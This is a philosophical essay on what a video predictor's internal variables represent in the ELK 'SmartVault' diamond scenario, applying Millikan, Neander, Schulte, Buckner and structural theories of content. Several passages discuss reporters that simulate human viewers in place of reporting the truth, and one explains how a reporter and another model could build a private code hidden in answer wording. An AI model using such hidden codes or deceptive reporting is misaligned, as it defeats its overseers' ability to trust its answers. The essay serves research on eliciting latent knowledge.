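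For a network, the equivalent of death is the end of training, which usually comes before anyone uses the network. Engineers could keep training the predictor for as long as the vault is open, but even then, Dretske's appeal to open-ended learning would help only if something else had already made the diamond the target. The animal learns new signs of food because food keeps following them, so the reward stays the same while the signs change. Suppose the engineers add a scale and a microphone as inputs, and the loss still compares the output with the next frame. The network then learns new signs of the next frame, and Dretske's argument favours the frame. If the engineers instead train the network to forecast the new sensors' readings, they have added new targets rather than new ways to detect an old one.

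### Opening the vault

A physical audit provides a training target that doesn't depend on the cameras. Suppose the owner opens the vault after a randomly chosen tenth of the episodes and tests the diamond by hand. The engineers then train a second output to predict the test result. In the thousand episodes described earlier, a single variable for the frame predicted the frames perfectly, and so did a pair of variables, one for the diamond and one for tampering.

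The audits favour the pair. The frame variable is high in 910 episodes, and the diamond is there in 900 of them. An audit output that has only this variable to go on can do no better than forecast 900/910, or about 0.989, whenever it is high. The average loss is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.011 + 10 \times 4.511}{1000} \approx 0.055$$

nats per audited episode, while an output that uses the diamond variable can reach zero. The effect is slow, because the owner would audit only about one of the ten episodes with a screen.

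The variable could now represent *the owner will record a diamond* instead of *the diamond is present*. These would differ if a thief took the diamond and returned it before the audit, or left a fake that the owner couldn't tell from the original. Prompt audits and better tests would make both cases less likely, but the output would still succeed by matching the owner's record.

How much that matters depends on the audit output's function. The least detailed explanation of the output's success mentions only the record if its function is to match the record, but has to mention the diamond if its function is to report on the diamond. Gradient descent alone gives no reason to choose the second function, but the engineers' purpose does, since they added the output to find out about the diamond. If design can confer functions, as Shea holds, it may be enough on a consumer-based theory that the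 engineers designed the output that uses *d*.

### Labels from people

Suppose a dog is trained to find drugs by getting a treat whenever its handler thinks it has picked the right suitcase. The treats depend on the handler's belief, but it still seems natural to say the dog is detecting drugs, because the handler hid them and is nearly always right. The dog might instead learn to watch where the handler looks, which would earn just as many treats. One could prevent this by not telling the handler where the drugs are and having someone out of sight decide when to give a treat.

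Human labels for the vault's videos create a similar problem. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the labels record what a person concluded from a video, so the human simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce them. Labels based on what really happened would favour the direct translator in cases where a viewer couldn't tell.

One way to get such labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers and then label the result. Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator knows that the camera was tampered with, so a reporter that simulates the viewer gives the wrong answer.

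The operator's label, unlike a viewer's, can change when the diamond disappears and the video stays the same. But Christiano and colleagues describe another reporter that does as well as the direct translator on these labels. It simulates a person who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It would fail later if a plan exploited a fact about transistors that people don't know.

Christiano and colleagues then consider using AI assistants to improve people's understanding. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may find things with less computation than any process that also explains them to people. Another proposal is for people to adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

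These counterexamples concern which reporter training would produce, but they also bear on what the reporter's states represent. If the labels always match what a thorough person would conclude, then that conclusion explains the reporter's success just as well as the diamond does. The two explanations predict different answers only in cases that no person could work out.

### A reporter that another model uses

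The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that many people submitted to a contest on this problem. A second model uses the reporter's answers to do a task, and training rewards the reporter when its answers help. In most versions, the second model guesses the predictor's internal activity. In others, it predicts future observations or does something physical, such as defending the sensors.

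This arrangement fits Millikan's theory well, because the reporter is a producer, the second model is a consumer, and training adapts them to work together. What the answers represent depends on the second model's task, since success at guessing internal activity depends on nothing outside the predictor, while success at defending the sensors depends on things in the vault.

The counterexample is that the two models could develop a private code. The reporter could hide information in the wording of its answers, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. If tampering happens in 1% of episodes, an honest yes-or-no answer about whether it happened carries about 0.08 bits on average, whereas a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often can carry a full bit per answer. Twenty coded answers could distinguish about a million situations.

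Some proposals made this harder by removing variation in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. Even so, many stories could fit the same video, and the reporter could encode information in its choice of story. The stories could differ on details such as whether anyone tampered with the camera.

Even if an answer had a distal function, it might not mean what its owner takes it to mean. Suppose that "yes, the diamond is there" became a code for the corridor lights being off, and that this helped the second model defend the sensors. On Millikan's theory, the answer would then represent that the lights are off, which is distal content, but an owner who took it as ordinary English would be badly misled.

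### The dispute over fine-tuning

After learning to predict text, many language models are trained further on human judgments. People rank several of a model's answers to the same prompt by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A separate network learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well with that network.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives a model functions that involve the world. They distinguish the model's proximate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from its ultimate functions, which are the broader goals it achieves by doing so. If raters reward true answers, the model's success depends on what the world is like, and producing true statements becomes an ultimate function. A false answer is then a failure to perform that function, even if the model is often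 wrong.

The necessary history could be short. Coelho Mollo and Millière think even brief fine-tuning would start to give content to a network whose weights arose purely by chance.

In the 2023 version of their paper, they denied that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, acquires such a function. But people write captions too, and what they write depends mostly on what is in the picture, so it isn't obvious why rankings should connect a model to the world when captions don't. The difference seems to be that raters are told to reward truth, whereas CLIP's training rewards matching each picture with whatever caption came with it. If so, the argument depends on the raters' standard as well as on what causes their rankings.

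*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds instead that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs. Suppose people rate answers to 1,000 questions. They believe the truth about 950 of them and share a mistaken belief about each of the other 50. A model that always gives the true answer gets 950 good ratings, while one that gives the answer the raters believe gets 1,000. If the 50 mistakes were random slips, a model could not predict them from the questions, and training would not favour belief over truth in this way.

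*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also holds that truths about the world reach language models only through the people who supply text and ratings, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

In Cojocariu's account, the rater reads some text and compares it with beliefs that come from living in the world, but only a number enters the model's training, making similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters. A frog has its own connection, because the frog itself represents the fly and goes hungry if the representation is wrong.

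Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon stop thinking of "outside" as a place with fresh air, because going out without a suit would kill them. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on what the settlers write. Its suggestions show that its information is out of date, but that information could still have been about the world, just as an old map can still be a map of a real city. The example is also weaker against the vault's predictor, which has a live camera. Cojocariu's point about hunger applies more directly, because nothing happens to the predictor when the diamond disappears.

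Williams takes a position between the two sides. Even if fine-tuning gives a model the task of getting things right, what its states represent depends on why it succeeds. It could get good ratings because its states match the facts or because they match what raters believe. Which explanation is correct is partly an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a model isn't cut off from the world just because its training signal depends on human beliefs. Otherwise, the steps between eating a fly and having offspring would cut a frog off too. But *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* has the stronger argument where raters share mistakes, because training then rewards the model for matching their false beliefs. The argument is weaker where raters check answers independently, for example by running code or measuring something.

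### Training on what happens

Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss machines that act. In a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues, an agent explored a virtual room, and whenever it looked at an object it received the object's name, such as "dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent got a reward if it followed an instruction such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states represent the virtual objects.

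On consumer-based theories, connecting a network to a body isn't enough to give its variables distal functions. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for the robot to carry out. The robot handles real apples, but its successes and failures didn't change the language model's weights, so they didn't give the model's variables distal functions.

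The regress hardly arises in a virtual room, because the program can read an object's position directly from the memory that determines it, without a sensor. With a real diamond, something has to detect whether the robot succeeded. If a camera is used, a robot hand between the lens and the diamond might look as if it were holding the diamond.

Even so, a robot that learns to pick up the diamond resembles the wild frog. It usually earned its reward by closing its hand on the diamond and lifting it, which required the diamond to be where its internal state placed it. The camera recorded the result afterwards, just as the frog is nourished after the catch. A camera can be fooled, and a feeding tube can nourish a frog that has caught nothing, but these possibilities don't matter if they played no part in the robot's or the frog's history. If many of the robot's rewards came from hovering in front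 of the lens, the diamond's position would no longer explain its success.

This gives *d* a distal function only if the robot's successes helped to shape *d* or the parts that use it. If an engineer trains the predictor on frames, freezes its weights and then attaches a robot arm, the result is more like SayCan.

### Systems that depend on the diamond

Suppose an owner checks a hundred vaults at the end of the year, copies the systems whose diamonds are still there, and scraps the rest. A system that let a diamond be swapped for a glass copy will survive if the glass deceives the owner, so this selection amounts to an audit with larger consequences.

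The case would be different if the diamond helped to keep the system running, much as flies help to keep frogs alive. For example, each vault might lend its diamond to a drilling company every morning, with the fee paying for the system's electricity. If glass replaced the diamond, the drill tip would shatter on the rock, the payments would stop, and the system would shut down, even if nobody worked out why.

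But any sufficiently hard tip would work in the drill, so a state selected this way might represent *something hard enough to drill with* rather than a diamond. The dispute over whether a frog represents flies or food raises the same problem. Most owners would worry less about such a state than about one that represents pictures.

Choosing between whole systems explains very little about their parts, as with the company that distributes the best of ten networks. Picking one system out of a hundred provides at most about 6.6 bits of information, far fewer than the number of weights in a large network. Many rounds of copying with small changes could eventually shape a part like *d*, but gradient descent would be much faster.

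### What each signal could make *d* about

The table shows the content *d* would have on three readings of the theory, assuming the training signal has shaped both *d* and its consumer.

| Training signal | The explanation stops at what registered success | It includes what the system acted on | It includes the usual cause of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Frame | Frame | Diamond |
| More sensors | Frames and readings | Frames and readings | Diamond |
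| Audits | Owner's record | Owner's record | Diamond |
| Ratings of videos | Rater's verdict | Rater's verdict | Diamond, if raters are usually right |
| Reward for lifting the diamond | Reward | Diamond | Diamond |
| Survival through drilling | Payment | Hard drill tip | Hard drill tip |

On the left-hand reading, the wild frog's state would be about nourishment in its stomach, and on the right-hand one, the breeder's frogs would represent flies. The middle reading avoids both results and is closest to how Millikan treats animals. If the engineers' purpose also counts, an audit output meant to report on the diamond could give *d* distal content on the middle reading too.

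*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further and proposes that content in AI systems doesn't depend on training history at all. It holds that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that each component's function is whatever it does to contribute. Hurshman had argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from people's intentions, because engineers don't know what the parts do. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because that was how the minerals served the builders' purpose.

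By the same reasoning, *d* could have the function of tracking the diamond even though no engineer thought of *d*. This would depend on how *d* helps the owner. If *d* helps only by making the forecast video match what the camera will show, its function may still be to track frames. If the owner connects *d* to an alarm that rings when *d* goes low, then from that day on its function is to track the diamond, without further training.

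The paper considers this an advantage, because people who study how networks work inside usually want to know how a part serves the system's present use. But it also makes content depend on how people use the network. If a film studio bought a copy to generate videos, *d* in the studio's copy would represent part of a picture, while *d* in the copy connected to the vault's alarm would represent a diamond, even though both copies had the same weights and training.

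## Other theories of content, and what reading the network requires

Millikan's theory assigns content to *d* based on the part of the network that uses it. Other theories start from the part that produces *d*, the pattern of relations *d* belongs to, or the way learning is changing *d*. If they all implied that *d* represents the diamond, the argument that it represents frames might only reflect a peculiarity of consumer-based theories.

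### What the early layers respond to

On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to. Responding is causal, so the thing represented must be able to cause the state. This rules out the main alternative to the diamond, the coming frame, because it doesn't yet exist when the early layers compute *d*. (The variational autoencoder is an exception during training, because the recorded outcome helps to produce *z*.) The remaining candidates are the past frames and whatever was in front of the camera when it took them.

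According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander holds that a system represents a distal cause rather than a nearer one if it responds to the nearer one as a means of responding to the distal one, and not the other way round. A toad, for example, responds to worms by responding to patterns of light, but not vice versa. Similarly, the network responds to the diamond by responding to past frames.

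This favours the diamond only if training selected the early layers for responding to it. A defender of frames could say that training selected those layers only for turning old frames into good forecasts. But a diamond usually stays in place from one frame to the next, so detecting it in the old frames is one way to forecast the new ones. If the network does this, Neander's theory gives *d* distal content more readily than Millikan's does.

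It may not be the content the owner wants, though. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* sets out Neander's test for which property of a thing a state responds to. The toad's worm cells fire at a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm, and don't fire at food that lacks a worm's shape and movement, so they respond to shape and movement rather than to food. By the same test, *d* goes high for a good glass copy and stays low for a diamond painted black, so at most it represents something on the pedestal that looks like a diamond.

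The owner also wants to know where the diamond will be after the plan, and a future position can't cause *d* any more than a future frame can. Neander's theory avoids the problem of thoughts about the future by covering only perception. A variable for the diamond's position in the past footage may qualify as perceptual, but one for its position after the plan would need a further theory of how contents about the future are built from simpler ones.

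### Constancy

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, agrees that content depends on what the producer responds to, but rejects Neander's way of excluding nearer causes. In one of Schulte's thought experiments, as Garson describes it, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to snap at the red ones. The toads respond to potassium by responding to redness, so by Neander's rule their state represents potassium, which they can't see. In the vault, suppose that a guard puts the diamond out only when the alarm is working, and that the alarm affects what happens later. By the same rule, *d* might represent that the alarm is working.

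Schulte relies instead on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a property while the sensory input changes. The toad's cells respond in the same way to an object one centimetre high whether it is about 29 centimetres away, where its image covers 2 degrees of the retina, or less than 2 centimetres away, where it covers 32. The object is present every time, while the retinal pattern varies. Schulte adds that the content must be the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes, which rules out a long list of retinal patterns. If several causes remain, the content is the nearest one, so the toad represents the red speck and not the potassium.

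A predictor could have something like constancy. With the lens described earlier, a diamond two centimetres wide covers 10 pixels at two metres and 5 at four. A variable that stays the same in both cases tracks the size of the object rather than the size of its image.

Garson objects that constancy is only a special case of Dretske's earlier proposal that many different sensory inputs lead to the same state. According to Garson, a state that the sight, sound or feel of a rattlesnake can trigger would work as well as one that depends on constancy, and Schulte's argument for constancy supports the general case. Garson also considers the preference for less disjunctive causes ad hoc, and prefers Dretske's appeal to animals that can keep learning new signs. On Garson's version, the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the animal learns, so no list of signs is ever the content,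 even if the list is complete when the animal dies.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has its own problems. Schulte's proposal is more useful for the vault. Gradient descent recruits signs for their value in predicting frames, so the Dretskean appeal to learning would again make frames the content.

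Balthazar raises two difficulties for Schulte. The first is that a capacity for constancy does not help determine content unless the system used it while selection was shaping the system. If the camera never moved, the lighting never changed and the diamond never left its pedestal, then the same patch of pixels appeared every time, and the patch is as good a candidate for the content as the diamond.

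The second difficulty remains even when the input varies. Suppose two surfaces fill an animal's view, a white one that reflects all the light and a grey one that reflects half. In light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. If the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system can keep seeing the first surface as white by treating the brightest region of the image as white. But then the image had a brightest region every time, just as the white surface was there every time.

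The two candidates differ when the light is uneven. If the white surface gets 3 units of light and the grey one gets 9, they reflect 3 and 4.5, and the system sees the grey surface as white. It is wrong about the surface but right about which region is brightest.

The same is true of any variable the network computes from past frames *b* and planned actions *a*:

$$d = g(b, a)$$

The inputs that make *d* high always have at least that in common. If they can be described only by a long list, Schulte can exclude them for being disjunctive. If they share a simple visual feature, as in the example of the two surfaces, it is hard to see what constancy adds. So on Schulte's theory, a predictor that learned only from frames can represent an external object, but only if its view varied in training and no simple feature of the images varied with the object.

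### A map of the vault

Structural accounts base content on a resemblance in which the relations among a set of inner states mirror the relations among the things they represent, and the system exploits the match. In the predictor, *d* might belong to a group of variables for the diamond, the lamp and the door, and the distances between these variables in the network's activity might mirror the distances between the objects.

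Williams divides exploitation into two questions. One is whether later processing responds to the relations among the inner states. Nicholas Shea gives an example where it wouldn't. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, and their hues might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence that language models respond to relations of this kind. Their models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. Adding the same vector to the activity for "China" changed the output to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. One could test the predictor similarly by finding the change in activity that moves the diamond a metre to the left in the forecast, adding it to the lamp's variable, and checking whether the lamp moves by the same amount.

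The other question is whether the network succeeds because its internal distances match the room or because they match something else with the same structure. A frame is flat, so a lamp three metres behind the diamond may appear next to it. If the internal distances follow the room, and the later layers need them to forecast views from many cameras, then the layout of the room explains the good forecasts better than the layout of any one frame does. On structural accounts, a network trained only on frames could therefore have distal content.

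However, on structural accounts, the network represents only the room's layout. A room with a hologram or a glass copy on the pedestal has the same layout as one with a diamond, so the network's inner variables mirror all three equally well. To get from *something at this position* to *a diamond*, a structural account needs a condition from another theory, for instance that a diamond was there during training.

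### Where the corrections are heading

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that a state represents whatever property it would likely come to track better if the system revised it to correct the system's own errors. Buckner explains this using Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus. The model is a network much like the SmartVault's predictor and learns to forecast its own next input.

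When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. On Buckner's theory, her concept already meant *cat* and she made a mistake, because children reliably go on to learn the difference. The theory implies that a frog that would never learn to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind.

A system can correct its concepts without being told the right answer. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking, hears none, and adjusts. The error is in a prediction about sensory input, but correcting it makes the concept track ducks more accurately. This seems promising for the predictor, since its loss doesn't need to be defined in terms of the diamond.

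Suppose a tenth of the gems on the pedestal are glass copies, the earlier footage shows each swap, and *d* is still high for both kinds. When the robot arm drags a gem across a window, the best forecast from *d* is a 0.9 chance of a deep scratch, which gives an average loss of 0.325 nats. A network that distinguishes diamonds from copies can reduce this loss to zero. If the arm does this in one episode out of a hundred, the distinction reduces the average loss by only about 0.003 nats per episode, but that still pushes the network toward making it. Buckner could then say that *d* was about diamonds all along, provided that training was likely to revise *d* itself and not to add a separate variable for copies.

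If no plan ever reveals the difference, there is no error to correct. William James asked whether we would distinguish coldness from wetness if every cold thing were wet and every wet thing cold. Buckner refuses to assign separate contents that a system could never learn to tell apart. On this view, *d* also represents a perfect copy and a photograph placed over the lens that matches every later frame.

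Buckner's theory also suggests an experiment, based on one with ravens. The birds first learned to look through a peephole to find hidden food and steal it. Later they hid their own food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if a rival could see them, although they couldn't see a rival's eyes. Buckner concludes that ravens represent seeing, not just the direction of another bird's gaze.

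Researchers could also train the predictor to recognize a new sign of the diamond, such as a number on a display in the room, and check whether it then makes the same forecasts from it that it had learned to make from the old signs. If it did, *d* would not be about one pattern in the past frames. But a variable for what the cameras would show could pass the same test.

The theory fits the predictor less well in two other ways. Training usually stops before anyone uses the network, and after that a new trick can keep fooling it, as pellets keep fooling a frog. Two networks halfway through training, with the same weights and the same past, could also differ in what *d* represents because only one is about to see footage of scratched windows. This may be acceptable, since Buckner ties content to the environment in which learning continues, but an engineer would have to look at film the network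 hasn't seen yet to find out what *d* represents now.

### Content, information and extraction

An owner who wants to find the diamond may not need *d* to represent it. It might be enough for the network to carry information about the diamond in a form that a person can extract.

Dretske's example of a doorbell shows how information differs from content. If the bell rings only when somebody is at the door, the ringing indicates a visitor. If squirrels start to ring it too, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In Dretske's strict sense of "indicate", a signal can't indicate something that isn't so, whereas a representation can be wrong. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories relying only on information don't fully explain how representations can be wrong, and tend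 to assign content to causes that are too near to the representation or too far from it.

Suppose that in the same thousand episodes, a screen over the lens always causes a faint flicker in one corner of the picture, and viewers overlook it. Suppose also that the predictor has a variable *m*, which is high when the next frame will show a diamond, and a variable *k*, which is high when that frame will flicker.

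| Episodes | *m* (picture of a diamond) | *k* (flicker) | Diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | High | Low | Yes |
| 90 | Low | Low | No |
| 10 | High | High | No |

On Millikan's theory, both variables are about frames, because the output head needed them to match the picture and the flicker. Yet the diamond is there exactly when *m* is high and *k* is low. A reader who sees neither variable has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Reading *m* removes 0.390 bits, and reading both variables removes all the uncertainty.

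People may still be unable to extract this information. Training on labels based on the video would favour a probe that reads only *m* over one that combines *m* and *k*, just as it favoured the human simulator over the direct translator. But someone who knew what the flicker meant could tell whether the diamond was present without training a probe.

A variable can also represent the diamond while carrying no information about it. Suppose an owner's audits gave *d* the function of tracking the diamond, and a fault then makes the early layers set *d* at random. On a historical theory, *d* still represents the diamond, but the owner can't learn anything about the diamond by reading it.

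In any case, the network can't know more about a particular episode than its input contains. Since it computes *d* from past frames and planned actions, *d* carries at most as much information about the diamond, *D*, as they do:

$$I(D; d) \le I(D; b, a)$$

The advantage of reading the network is that the network has already interpreted the footage. But if a theft leaves no trace in the footage or the plan, none of the network's variables can reveal it.

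### What the predictor "knows"

Christiano and colleagues want to extract what the predictor knows, and they hold that the facts at issue are not philosophically difficult. This is plausible. Whether a thief has taken the diamond is an ordinary question of fact, though there may be borderline cases, such as a diamond ground to powder.

Everyone can agree that the diamond is gone in the ten episodes with a screen and still disagree about whether a network with *m* and *k* knows that it is gone.

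Christiano and colleagues suggest defining a predictor's knowledge as what it uses to get a low loss. By this definition, the network with *m* and *k* knows that the picture will show a diamond and that it will flicker. It doesn't know that the diamond is gone, because it never combines the two variables to infer that. A network with separate variables for the diamond and for tampering does know, because if researchers held its diamond variable low, its forecasts would fail in all 900 episodes where the diamond stays.

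Like consumer theory, the suggestion disregards information that the network carries but doesn't use, and it connects use with success. Researchers could therefore rely on a definition in terms of use to choose which variables to study, without first settling the philosophical dispute.

It also shares consumer theory's difficulty in describing what the network uses. Holding a variable low shows that the forecasts depend on it, but not whether the network was using the fact that the diamond was there or the fact that an uncovered camera would show one. These descriptions disagree only about substitutes that would look right to every uncovered camera, and the definition gives a sensible result for those. Detecting a swap that never affects a frame wouldn't lower the loss, so the predictor needn't contain information about it, and a reporter that missed it wouldn't be omitting any of the predictor's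 information.

When the predictor makes a bad forecast, the owner may want to know what it wrongly represented as true. The definition of knowledge doesn't answer that question, because knowledge has to be true. Millikan's theory can, because a state keeps the content it got from past successes even when that content is false.

### Interpretations that come too cheaply

The opposing worry is that a reporter could interpret the predictor's states so that its answers come out true under that interpretation without matching the world. Suppose people are sure of the right answer in the 990 episodes without a screen. A reporter that agrees with them on all of those can still answer "yes" or "no" in each of the other ten. That leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, of which the direct translator gives one.

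Resemblance is just as easy to find. For any thousand objects, one can define relations among them that mirror those among a thousand states of the network. Williams notes that philosophers have worried about this since at least 1928. Structural accounts therefore require the system to exploit the resemblance.

Requiring the reporter to rely on variables the predictor uses would exclude most of the 1,024 sets, which divide the ten episodes arbitrarily, but not an interpretation on which every answer is about the film. Then "the diamond is on the pedestal" means that the film shows it there, much as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories. The reporter could answer questions about the lock, the guard and the window in the same way and never contradict itself or a later frame. It would therefore pass the consistency checks that Christiano and colleagues expect researchers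 to use to choose between interpretations.

Only comparing an answer with the vault itself can show that the film reading is wrong. Checking one of the ten episodes by hand would refute it, because the film shows a diamond and the pedestal is empty. That check would also halve the possible sets of answers, from 1,024 to 512.
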